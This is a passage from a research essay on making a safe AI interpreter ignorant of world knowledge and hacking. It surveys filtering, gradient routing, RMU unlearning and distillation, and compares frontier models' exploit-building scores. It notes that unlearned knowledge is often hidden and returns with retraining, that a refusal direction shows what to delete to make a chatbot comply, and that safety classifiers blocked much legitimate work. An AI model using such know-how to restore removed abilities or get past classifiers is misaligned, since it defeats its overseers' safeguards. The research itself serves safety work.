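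Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens in the training data. Claude models described features from sparse dictionary learning and sorted them into medical and non-medical. Tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features were labelled medical, as were neighbouring tokens that activated one. Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on all the training data. They aimed to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not just obvious medical words.

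They then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights in two ways. In one, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token.

Placeholders worked better than document filtering. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their scores fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in other subjects.

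Although the models had almost no medical knowledge, a probe on their activations distinguished medical tokens from others nearly as well as a probe on an ordinary model. It was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were mostly separating familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. An interpreter with a gap like this could be useful, because it might detect that a feature lies outside its knowledge and pass the examples to a person.

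### Confining a topic to removable weights

Filtering depends on good labels, because the model learns from every document the filter misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method that is less sensitive to labeling mistakes. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the example is about. Examples about the unwanted topic then change only one part of the network, which developers can delete when training ends.

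Shilov and colleagues used a version of this to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

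The finished model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. It was also slightly worse at everything else, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as did a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

To test the effect of bad labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the network learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as it would normally learn from about 1 million. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, even unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights. This suggests the method might work for removing a subject too large to label completely.

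Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each topic its own small module in every layer. One of their models, with 800 million weights, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its topic out of the training data, and this held in separate tests on models with up to 5 billion weights. The deleted knowledge was harder to restore than unlearned knowledge, but this was tested with only about half a million tokens of retraining.

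A model with four such modules can run in 16 combinations, with each module on or off. Researchers could measure the same interpreter's skill with its virology module on and off, which would give them a matched pair for the separation test without training a second model.

However, deleting a module removes only what the model couldn't learn from the rest of its training data. Roland and colleagues also trained a model on children's stories, with a separate module for each of four story topics. Without the module for stories about deadlines, the model predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through training. A model trained with those stories filtered out did about as well, matching an ordinary model 65% of the way through. Most of what a model needs to predict stories about deadlines can also be learned from other stories.

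### Editing the trained model

Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts with a finished model. The best-known method is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It trains the model to produce meaningless activations on the unwanted topic while keeping its other activations as they were. In simplified form, training minimises:

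average over unwanted text of |h − r|² + α × average over other text of |h − h₀|²

Here h is the edited model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text, and r is a fixed random target. The number α sets the weight given to preserving everything else.

Suppose activations have two numbers and the target r is (0, 5). A sentence about viruses gives (3, 1), so its squared distance from r is 3² + 4² = 25. A possible edit moves it to (1, 4), which reduces the squared distance to 2. The same edit moves a sentence about cooking from (2, 2) to (2, 3), which adds 1 × α to the total. The edit lowers the total from 25 to 3 if α is 1 but raises it to 32 if α is 30, so training favours the edit only in the first case.

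RMU can make a model do badly on the unwanted topic without removing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. A fact is gone only if the edited weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, nobody should be able to tell from the weights whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. In symbols, the mutual information between the edited weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero:

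I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can directly measure whether a large model's weights still contain facts it was made to unlearn, so Deeb and Roger tested for them indirectly. They used RMU and two other methods to unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning when one event happened shouldn't reveal the date of an unrelated one, so any improvement on the 157 would have to come from information still in the weights.

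After this retraining, the edited models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining. Correcting for guessing, as in the test for separation, lowers that figure a little. For example, if the original scored 80% on four-option questions, the 88% would become about 83%. Either way, the methods had hidden most of the facts instead of removing them.

Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't work for skills. Practising some programming problems teaches a model to solve others, so improvement on those others wouldn't show that the model already had the skill. The same would apply to a skill like reading people.

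Even unrelated training can undo unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also warns that ordinary training on harmless tasks can unintentionally reverse unlearning. If developers used unlearning to remove a model's world knowledge and then taught it to interpret networks, much of that knowledge might therefore return. They could teach it interpretation first, but the unlearning might then damage the new skill. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they contain.

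### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can behave almost exactly as if it lacked some knowledge and still have it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on both English and Korean text. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

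A fresh model with random weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. So the bilingual model's advantage in relearning Korean came from something left in its weights that its outputs didn't reveal. A test of whether an interpreter's world knowledge has been removed should include retraining, because a low score on a knowledge test doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

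This suggested a better way to remove knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues first used ordinary unlearning to suppress Korean in a model that knew both English and Korean. Then they trained a fresh model to match the edited model's outputs, a process called distillation. The fresh model learned English but not Korean, because the edited model's outputs contained so little Korean. The researchers did the same with arithmetic, removing multiplication and division but keeping addition and subtraction. In some tests, the fresh models relearned the missing skill almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

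The quality of the first edit matters. With RMU, the model kept 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction but still got 6.8% of the unwanted multiplication and division problems right. A method that trains the model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted topic did better, with 80% and 1.3%. Distilling the RMU model also gave weaker protection than distilling the model edited with this method.

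Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it. They changed every weight according to:

new weight = (1 − α) × edited weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a random number of −0.2 give a damaged weight of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.188. The undamaged edited model was then distilled into the damaged one. More damage made the removed knowledge harder to restore, but the model took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

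The results were more mixed on Gemma 2, a real model with 2 billion weights. The unwanted knowledge became harder to restore, but scores on a broad academic test fell by about 5%. The repair used a tiny fraction of the text in Gemma's original training, so a developer with more computing power could probably do better.

### Comparing how fast knowledge returns

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during training. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 steps of ordinary training they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the discarded documents. Such steps can wreck a finished model, but here the next 50 ordinary steps could repair damage to other abilities.

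The table shows how many tokens on the missing topic models needed before they predicted it as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology, 254 million weights (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion weights (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Removable weights | 92 million | not tested |
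| Filtering with suppression during training | not tested | 2.09 million |

The two columns aren't comparable because the models, topics and training differed. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to a model they had already filtered, which is why it did slightly better there than filtering alone. Rathi and Radford applied RMU to unfiltered models. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and undoing token filtering with placeholders took 13 times as many.

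Relearning medicine took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during training as after filtering alone (2.09 million versus 0.10 million), and this advantage grew with the size of the model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data. On medical questions, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering by the end of a longer round of retraining.

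Filtering failed much sooner here than in O'Brien and colleagues' models, where it held for 305 million tokens. This is probably partly because predicting medical text depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly, while O'Brien and colleagues asked about specific facts. Anyone claiming that an interpreter is durably ignorant should say whether they measured text prediction or knowledge of specific facts.

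No method can stop a model from learning what someone teaches it. An interpreter that keeps updating its weights as it works would need much stronger protection than one with fixed weights.

### Separating facts from reasoning in the weights

All the methods above need examples of the unwanted topic. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to find weights that store memorised material regardless of topic. If this worked well enough, developers could remove facts about the world without listing them.

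The method relies on the curvature of a model's error, meaning how sharply the error rises when the weights move slightly in a particular direction. Suppose a small move in one direction raises the error by 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while an equally small move in another raises it by 100 on one text and doesn't change it on the rest. The average rise is 1 for the first direction and 0.1 for the second. The first is probably part of a mechanism the model uses all the time, and the second part of something it memorised from one text. Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages for a model with 7 billion weights and removed the low-curvature directions from the MLPs in three of its layers.

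Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of passages that it had memorised from its training data. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

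This is some of the best evidence that reasoning and factual recall depend on partly different weights. But the edit is a poor way to make an interpreter without world knowledge, because the model kept most of its facts and lost more of its mathematical ability than its factual knowledge. In one school maths problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model had either memorised its arithmetic or relied on narrow, precise directions in its weights to do it.

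Losing arithmetic might not matter much, because an interpreter could run code instead. It matters more that common facts survived. Accuracy fell by 78% on the rarest type of fact tested, the names of companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on common types, such as countries' largest cities. A model uses common facts in so many contexts that they are hard to distinguish from its general machinery. An edit like this would therefore remove obscure facts first and leave the broad knowledge of the world that the interpreter is supposed to lack.

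Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

### From virology to the whole world

Virology is a narrow topic with its own vocabulary. It takes up a small share of the training data, and a model can learn to write, reason and program without it. O'Brien and colleagues could discard 8–9% of their documents and make up for them by training on the rest for slightly more than one pass.

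World knowledge is in nearly every sentence. To remove it from "The ferry to Calais left late because the crew were on strike", a token filter would have to hide "ferry", "Calais", "crew" and "strike". That leaves "The … to … left late because the … were on …", which might teach a model some grammar but not much else. A document filter would discard the sentence. If 1% of O'Brien and colleagues' 550 billion training tokens remained after filtering, a model would have to read those 5.5 billion tokens 100 times to get the same amount of training. Developers would then be better off with narrow training from scratch on generated data.

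Removing so much text would probably also hurt general ability. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as low quality. Mohri studied quality rather than subject matter, but the result suggests that large models learn something useful from almost any text.

The other methods have much the same problem. Shilov and colleagues could confine knowledge of biology to a small part of each layer, but a part reserved for all world knowledge would have to do most of the network's computation. Deleting it would leave a network that could do very little. RMU requires examples of text to preserve, and hardly any ordinary text is free of world knowledge.

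Removing knowledge of one subject also tends to damage knowledge of related ones. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppressing medical knowledge raised a measure of error by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones. World knowledge is closely related to everyday language and to the software libraries that an interpreter has to use, so removing it may damage knowledge of those too.

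Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment removed Korean, which made up half of the model's training data, but left the model's knowledge of people and places. The training data also included a billion tokens of English, which describe much the same world, so the experiment isn't a counterexample.

Distillation might still help if developers trained a fresh model to reproduce only the work on mathematical networks of an interpreter with ordinary world knowledge. Facts about the world could then reach the fresh model only through that work. Lee, Foote and colleagues didn't try this, and the fresh model might learn nothing more than it could from a generated curriculum. But it could copy an experienced interpreter's choice of experiments, which a generator of random networks can't provide.

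Removing only the dangerous parts of world knowledge is more realistic, but it works better for some kinds of knowledge than others. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text has given much less reliable protection than filtering out biology. They suspect filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Knowing what persuades a reviewer is probably closer to a general tendency, since an interpreter can learn a little of it from almost any conversation or newspaper article. If so, filtering would be better at keeping an interpreter ignorant of weapons than at addressing Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation.

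### Working facts out and looking them up

A model can sometimes work out a fact that developers have removed. If it has lost the year a woman died but retains the facts that she was born in 1900 and lived to 80, it can calculate the year. For this reason, Deeb and Roger had to restrict their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess. To stop a model from recovering a fact, developers would also have to remove the facts that imply it, and then the facts that imply those. The better the model is at reasoning, the more they would have to remove. This is a problem for an interpreter, which has to be very good at drawing conclusions from scattered evidence. The interpreter could also use this ability to infer its own situation.

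A filtered model can also get the missing facts from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining on the topic and access to the abstracts.

An interpreter's ability to use supplied facts is partly an advantage. People could give it a short glossary for one protein model and take the glossary away afterwards, so it would have only the biology it needed for that job. Merullo and colleagues' edited model still answered questions well from a supplied text, which suggests that a model can lose some of the knowledge stored in its weights and still use a reference book. The drawback is that an interpreter studying a chatbot would also get facts from the chatbot.

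These experiments tested models on exams, reading, reasoning, arithmetic and text prediction. None measured whether a model could still interpret networks after losing the knowledge. Good scores on these tests are mildly encouraging, but interpretation might depend on the missing knowledge in ways the tests don't reveal.

O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could now run a small version of the test for separation. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same design and were trained on the same number of tokens. They are too weak to run experiments on their own, but researchers could train both to label features from example texts, with no biology in the training examples, and then compare their labels. If the filtered model did worse only on features related to biological weapons, it would have lost the names of some features but kept its skill at labelling.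 If it also did worse on features for grammar or code, removing the knowledge would have reduced that skill too.

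## Whether code skill brings the ability to exploit software

An interpreter has to write code, run experiments and analyze unfamiliar mechanisms. A model that does all this well might work out how to break into programs even if developers left every published account of a break-in out of its training data. Leaving out those accounts would be much easier than leaving out general world knowledge.

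### What the two kinds of work share

Exploiting software takes two steps. An attacker first finds a flaw, meaning a place where a program can do something its makers didn't intend. The attacker then builds an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something forbidden.

Finding flaws has a lot in common with interpretation, because both involve comparing what a mechanism is supposed to do with what it really does. The student who recognised MD5 inside Jane Street's network also found a bug that the firm had missed. Building exploits has less in common with it:

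| Skill or knowledge | Interpreting a network | Exploiting software |
|---|---|---|
| Following values through a long computation | Needed | Needed |
| Choosing inputs that reveal hidden behaviour | Needed | Needed |
| Writing and fixing code | Usually needed | Needed |
| Statistics and linear algebra | Needed | Rarely needed |
| How particular browsers and operating systems work | Not needed | Needed |
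| Getting past defences | Not needed | Usually needed |

An interpreter can read or change any activation and repeat an experiment as often as needed, while an attacker usually sees less of the target and may get only one attempt. A network's computation consists mostly of multiplication and addition in a fixed order, so studying it teaches little about how a browser manages memory.

The amount of programming an interpreter needs depends on its tools. Khan and colleagues' agents wrote ordinary code, but an interpreter could instead use a few fixed commands, such as running the target on an input or overwriting an activation. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler is even more restricted, since it can write only RASP programs. A model like that couldn't write a browser exploit, however intelligent it was, because it wouldn't have learned any language that browsers run. It could also run only the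 experiments its designers had foreseen.

An interpreter will unavoidably learn about weaknesses in the networks it studies. For example, if it finds the direction that controls a chatbot's refusals, it has also found what someone with the weights could delete to make the chatbot comply. This section therefore considers only whether an interpreter could exploit ordinary software.

### Why models tend to improve at everything together

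In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Language models show a similar pattern, though researchers at first disagreed about how many factors explain it. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors behind models' scores in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found only one in the same year.

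*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, analyses a larger collection of scores that the group gathered. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation. If 20 benchmarks were unrelated and varied equally, the best sum would account for only about 5%. The largest weights in the actual sum were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general ability. None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights is a hacking test.

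The next component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, so the component may reflect what a developer chose to work on.

Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any two tests will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025, even if they measure unrelated skills.

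These correlations can't settle what would happen if someone trained a model narrowly. Suppose a company releases four models, giving them 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of practice at coding and the same amounts at hacking. In one possible world, each unit of practice adds 10 points to the skill practised and nothing to the other. In another, hacking practice is useless, and each unit of coding practice adds 10 points to both skills. The four models get identical scores in both worlds:

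| Model | Coding score | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 |
| Second | 40 | 40 |
| Third | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 80 | 80 |
| Narrow model, if the skills are separate | 80 | 0 |
| Narrow model, if coding brings hacking | 80 | 80 |

The narrow model has 8 units of coding practice and no hacking practice. The correlation among the first four models is perfect in both worlds, so we can't use it to determine which of the last two rows is right.

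Epoch AI calls these possibilities "contingent" and "deep". In a contingent world, models improve at everything because developers pay for improvement at everything. In a deep world, raising one underlying ability raises all the others. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view. Go programs show that narrow skill is possible, but Go has little in common with other tasks, while coding and hacking have a lot in common. A more informative test would be to leave hacking out of a model's training and see whether the model learns to hack anyway.

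### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security tasks, and that the model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

If that is right, it is a serious problem for an interpreter that is supposed to be unable to hack, because interpretation needs roughly those abilities. However, leaving out security exercises removes much less than leaving out security knowledge would. Models like Mythos Preview learn from enormous amounts of web text, including hacking textbooks, reports of software flaws and discussions among the people who find them. It had almost certainly been trained on a great deal of this material before it practised coding.

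The jump in ability was real. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models build exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found an improvement, especially in simulated attacks with many stages.

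Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models may therefore have been nearly as good at finding flaws, though far worse at exploiting them.

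Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives a clearer view of how these abilities relate to coding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that the company didn't deliberately train it on security tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had also withheld such training from the previous model, Opus 4.8. The table compares both with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with safeguards switched off in the security tests:

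| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a program without seeing its code (checks passed) | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Find a flaw in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete a simulated multi-stage attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |
| Build a working exploit for Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |

The first two columns are discouraging because Opus 5 built working exploits about six times as often as Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic gave neither model targeted training in hacking. Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, rose only from 69.2% for Opus 4.8 to 79.2% for Opus 5. A fairly modest improvement in ordinary programming can evidently come with a very large improvement in exploitation.

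The last two columns are more hopeful for an interpreter. In the rebuilding test, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. It can't use tools that translate the compiled program back into readable code. Of the four tests, this is the most like interpretation, because the model has to recover a mechanism through experiments. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on this test and almost as well at finding flaws, but was far behind at exploiting them. So a model can match another at working out what a program does and still be much worse at exploiting it.

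Anthropic didn't build Opus 5 and Mythos 5 to be otherwise identical, so the cause of the gap between them is unclear. Both scored over 90% on the rebuilding test, which may be too easy to show a difference between them. The gap is also smaller on other tests. AISI gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack and found it about as capable as Mythos 5. The early Opus 5 took over one network completely in 8 out of 10 attempts, and on another it got a step further than any model before it.

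Even where the gap is widest, Opus 5 is far from harmless, because it still built an exploit in more than half of its attempts at Firefox.

### Trying to hold hacking back

Besides leaving out training, a developer can actively try to reduce a model's cybersecurity abilities. ITPro reported that Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these abilities while training Opus 4.7, the first model it released after restricting Mythos Preview.

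The result looked roughly as hoped. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at cybersecurity. Normally one would expect both to rise. But without an ordinarily trained version of Opus 4.7 for comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the effort achieved or how much it reduced coding ability.

Opus 4.7 did improve on at least one security test. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On one contract, every Claude model in the comparison failed except Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

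The filtering and unlearning methods described earlier are other ways to lower hacking ability. For example, developers could delete a cybersecurity module like the one in Roland and colleagues' work. But Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text about security, and a model can lose that ability and still work out an exploit by reasoning.

Another option is to leave the ability in place and block its use. Anthropic runs a probe on Opus 5's activations during every conversation. The probe passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. The rules are meant to separate defence from attack. They allow the model to look for flaws in source code, which helps programmers fix their own work, but not in compiled programs, which attackers study more often.

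It is hard to draw that line without blocking legitimate work. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks in science, engineering and computing, the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the public model from the same family as Mythos 5, intervened in 26% of attempts and handed requests to a weaker model. The looser classifiers on Opus 5 intervened in 4%. Some of the tasks involve biology, which may have triggered separate safeguards, but much of the blocked work was presumably legitimate. Classifiers might also block an interpreter's work, since taking apart a network's weights looks more like studying a compiled program than reading source code.

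Blocking also doesn't make the interpreter ignorant. The ability to exploit software is still in the weights, and anyone who obtained them could run the model without the classifiers.

### The gap in open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models in general ability and seem to trail them further at hacking. If hacking skill came automatically with general ability, the two gaps should be about equal.

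Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at 93 days on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured this by taking the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and looking back to the day a public closed model first reached its score on a broad index. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months, using GLM-5.3 from another Chinese company, Z.ai, as the open-weight model.

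These figures probably overstate the difference. They come from different indexes and months, and concern different models. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap is easier to compare with its cybersecurity figure because both use Epoch's methods. It puts open-weight models an average of four months behind from January to May 2026. On that basis, they are only two or three months further behind at hacking than in general.

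AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, a range that overlaps with both figures. The estimated gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The two gaps are better compared for a single model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot AI released its weights on 4 November, it was 64 days behind by Raschka's general measure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 had come out on 9 June, 148 days before Kimi's weights. Kimi was therefore about two months behind in general and about five months behind at hacking, although the two measures differ in method and three simulated networks are a small sample.

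The extra delay suggests that hacking ability depends on something besides general ability. Closed developers might have better training for long tasks, for example, or open-weight developers might choose their training to do well on popular coding benchmarks. Nobody has shown that Moonshot AI or Z.ai tried to limit their models' hacking ability. The delay also separates hacking from general ability by only a few months, and an interpreter that could hack as well as the best models of three months earlier would not be meaningfully safer.

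### Known flaws and new ones

A model may be able to find a software flaw it has never read about. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 12 smart contracts whose flaws became public only after the models' training data ended. Given eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation, and it must have worked out the flaws because it couldn't have remembered them.

Mythos Preview can also invent a method. In another of Cheng and colleagues' tests, the model received flaws that developers had already fixed and had to build exploits for them. For one flaw, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, and the model built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, had once discussed the technique it used privately and dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public description of it.

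A developer can therefore keep a model ignorant of particular exploits without making it any less able to find new ones. That ignorance is also easy to undo, because a model can read about a flaw while it works. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes pointed to the flaws, so the model didn't need to know about them beforehand.

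Mythos Preview had never seen those 12 flaws, but it had probably read about hundreds like them, and it knew the languages and systems involved. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same without having learned anything about security.

The test for separation described earlier could help settle this. Both twins would train on the same code, but only one would see writing about security, and researchers would test both on interpretation and on flaws reported after training. If the filtered model interpreted networks as well as its twin but rarely built a working exploit, then the ability to exploit software would depend mainly on what a model had read about it, and filtering would be a practical way to make an interpreter safer. If the filtered model soon rediscovered the usual methods by reasoning about the code, filtering would only slow it down. The results from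 Opus 5 make the second outcome seem more likely for a model very good at general programming. The result would matter little for an interpreter limited to a few commands for running and changing networks, because it couldn't write the exploit.

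## What an interpreter would learn from its own work

Suppose developers build an interpreter that knows a lot about networks and almost nothing about the world, and its first job is to explain part of a chatbot. The chatbot's weights hold facts about geography, medicine, software and people, so the interpreter might learn from them what its developers deliberately left out.

### How facts could leak

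To explain how a language model answers questions about capital cities, an interpreter has to find where the model stores the capitals and what it retrieves for each country. An interpreter that could do this for any question could extract any fact the model stores. Microscope AI depends on the same possibility, but there learning the facts is the goal.

What the interpreter learns would depend partly on what its developers show it. Language models handle text as numbered tokens, and developers keep a list of the text that each number stands for. Without the list, the interpreter might find that the chatbot answers a certain kind of question about token 4,172 with token 881. People with the list could see that the tokens are "France" and "Paris", but the interpreter would learn only that one number goes with the other.

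Hiding the list gives less protection than it seems. After studying thousands of such pairs, the interpreter would know which tokens behave alike and which go together. It could also copy a persuasive sentence out of the chatbot, token by token, without knowing what the words refer to. If people then used the list to decode its report, the sentence would be just as persuasive.

With the list, the interpreter hardly needs to read the weights, because it can ask the chatbot questions. It already has to run the chatbot to test its explanations. Reading facts from activations is currently much harder than asking. The verbalizers in Li and colleagues' experiments scored zero on invented facts that they hadn't already learned.

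### What the interpreter would keep

An interpreter can handle a fact without keeping it. If its weights are fixed, its parametric knowledge never changes, and anything it finds in the chatbot disappears when the job ends unless someone saves it:

| Interpreter | During a job | On the next job |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, nothing saved | Can use any facts it finds | Has lost them |
| Fixed weights, saved notes | Can use any facts it finds | Has whatever is in the notes |
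| Weights updated after each job | Can use any facts it finds | May have facts that nobody wrote down |

Even an interpreter that saves nothing between jobs could learn a lot during one. A million tokens of working text hold about 750,000 English words, as much as several long novels. Fixed weights therefore stop an interpreter from carrying what it learns to the next job, but it can still learn during a job, when it writes the explanations people rely on.

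Developers could also make the facts permanent without meaning to. If they trained the next version of the interpreter on reports by the current one, any facts in the reports could end up in the new version's weights.

### Chess concepts that people learned from a network

Some of the best evidence that knowledge can be drawn out of a network comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in the network's activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have, then tried to teach these to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship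 titles.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along continuations it rejected. They looked for a direction v that scored at least as high on the preferred one at every step:

v · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations on a rejected line)

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. The activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 3) on a rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives 3 and then 4 on the preferred line and 1 and then 2 on the rejected one, so it qualifies. The direction (0, 1) gives 1 and then 2 on the preferred line and 1 and then 3 on the rejected one, so it fails at the second step, where 2 is less than 3.

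Most of the directions they found were not useful for teaching. They tested this by taking an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving a concept, training it on some of those positions and testing it on others. This removed 97.6% of the directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games could account for those directions about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

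Each grandmaster tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

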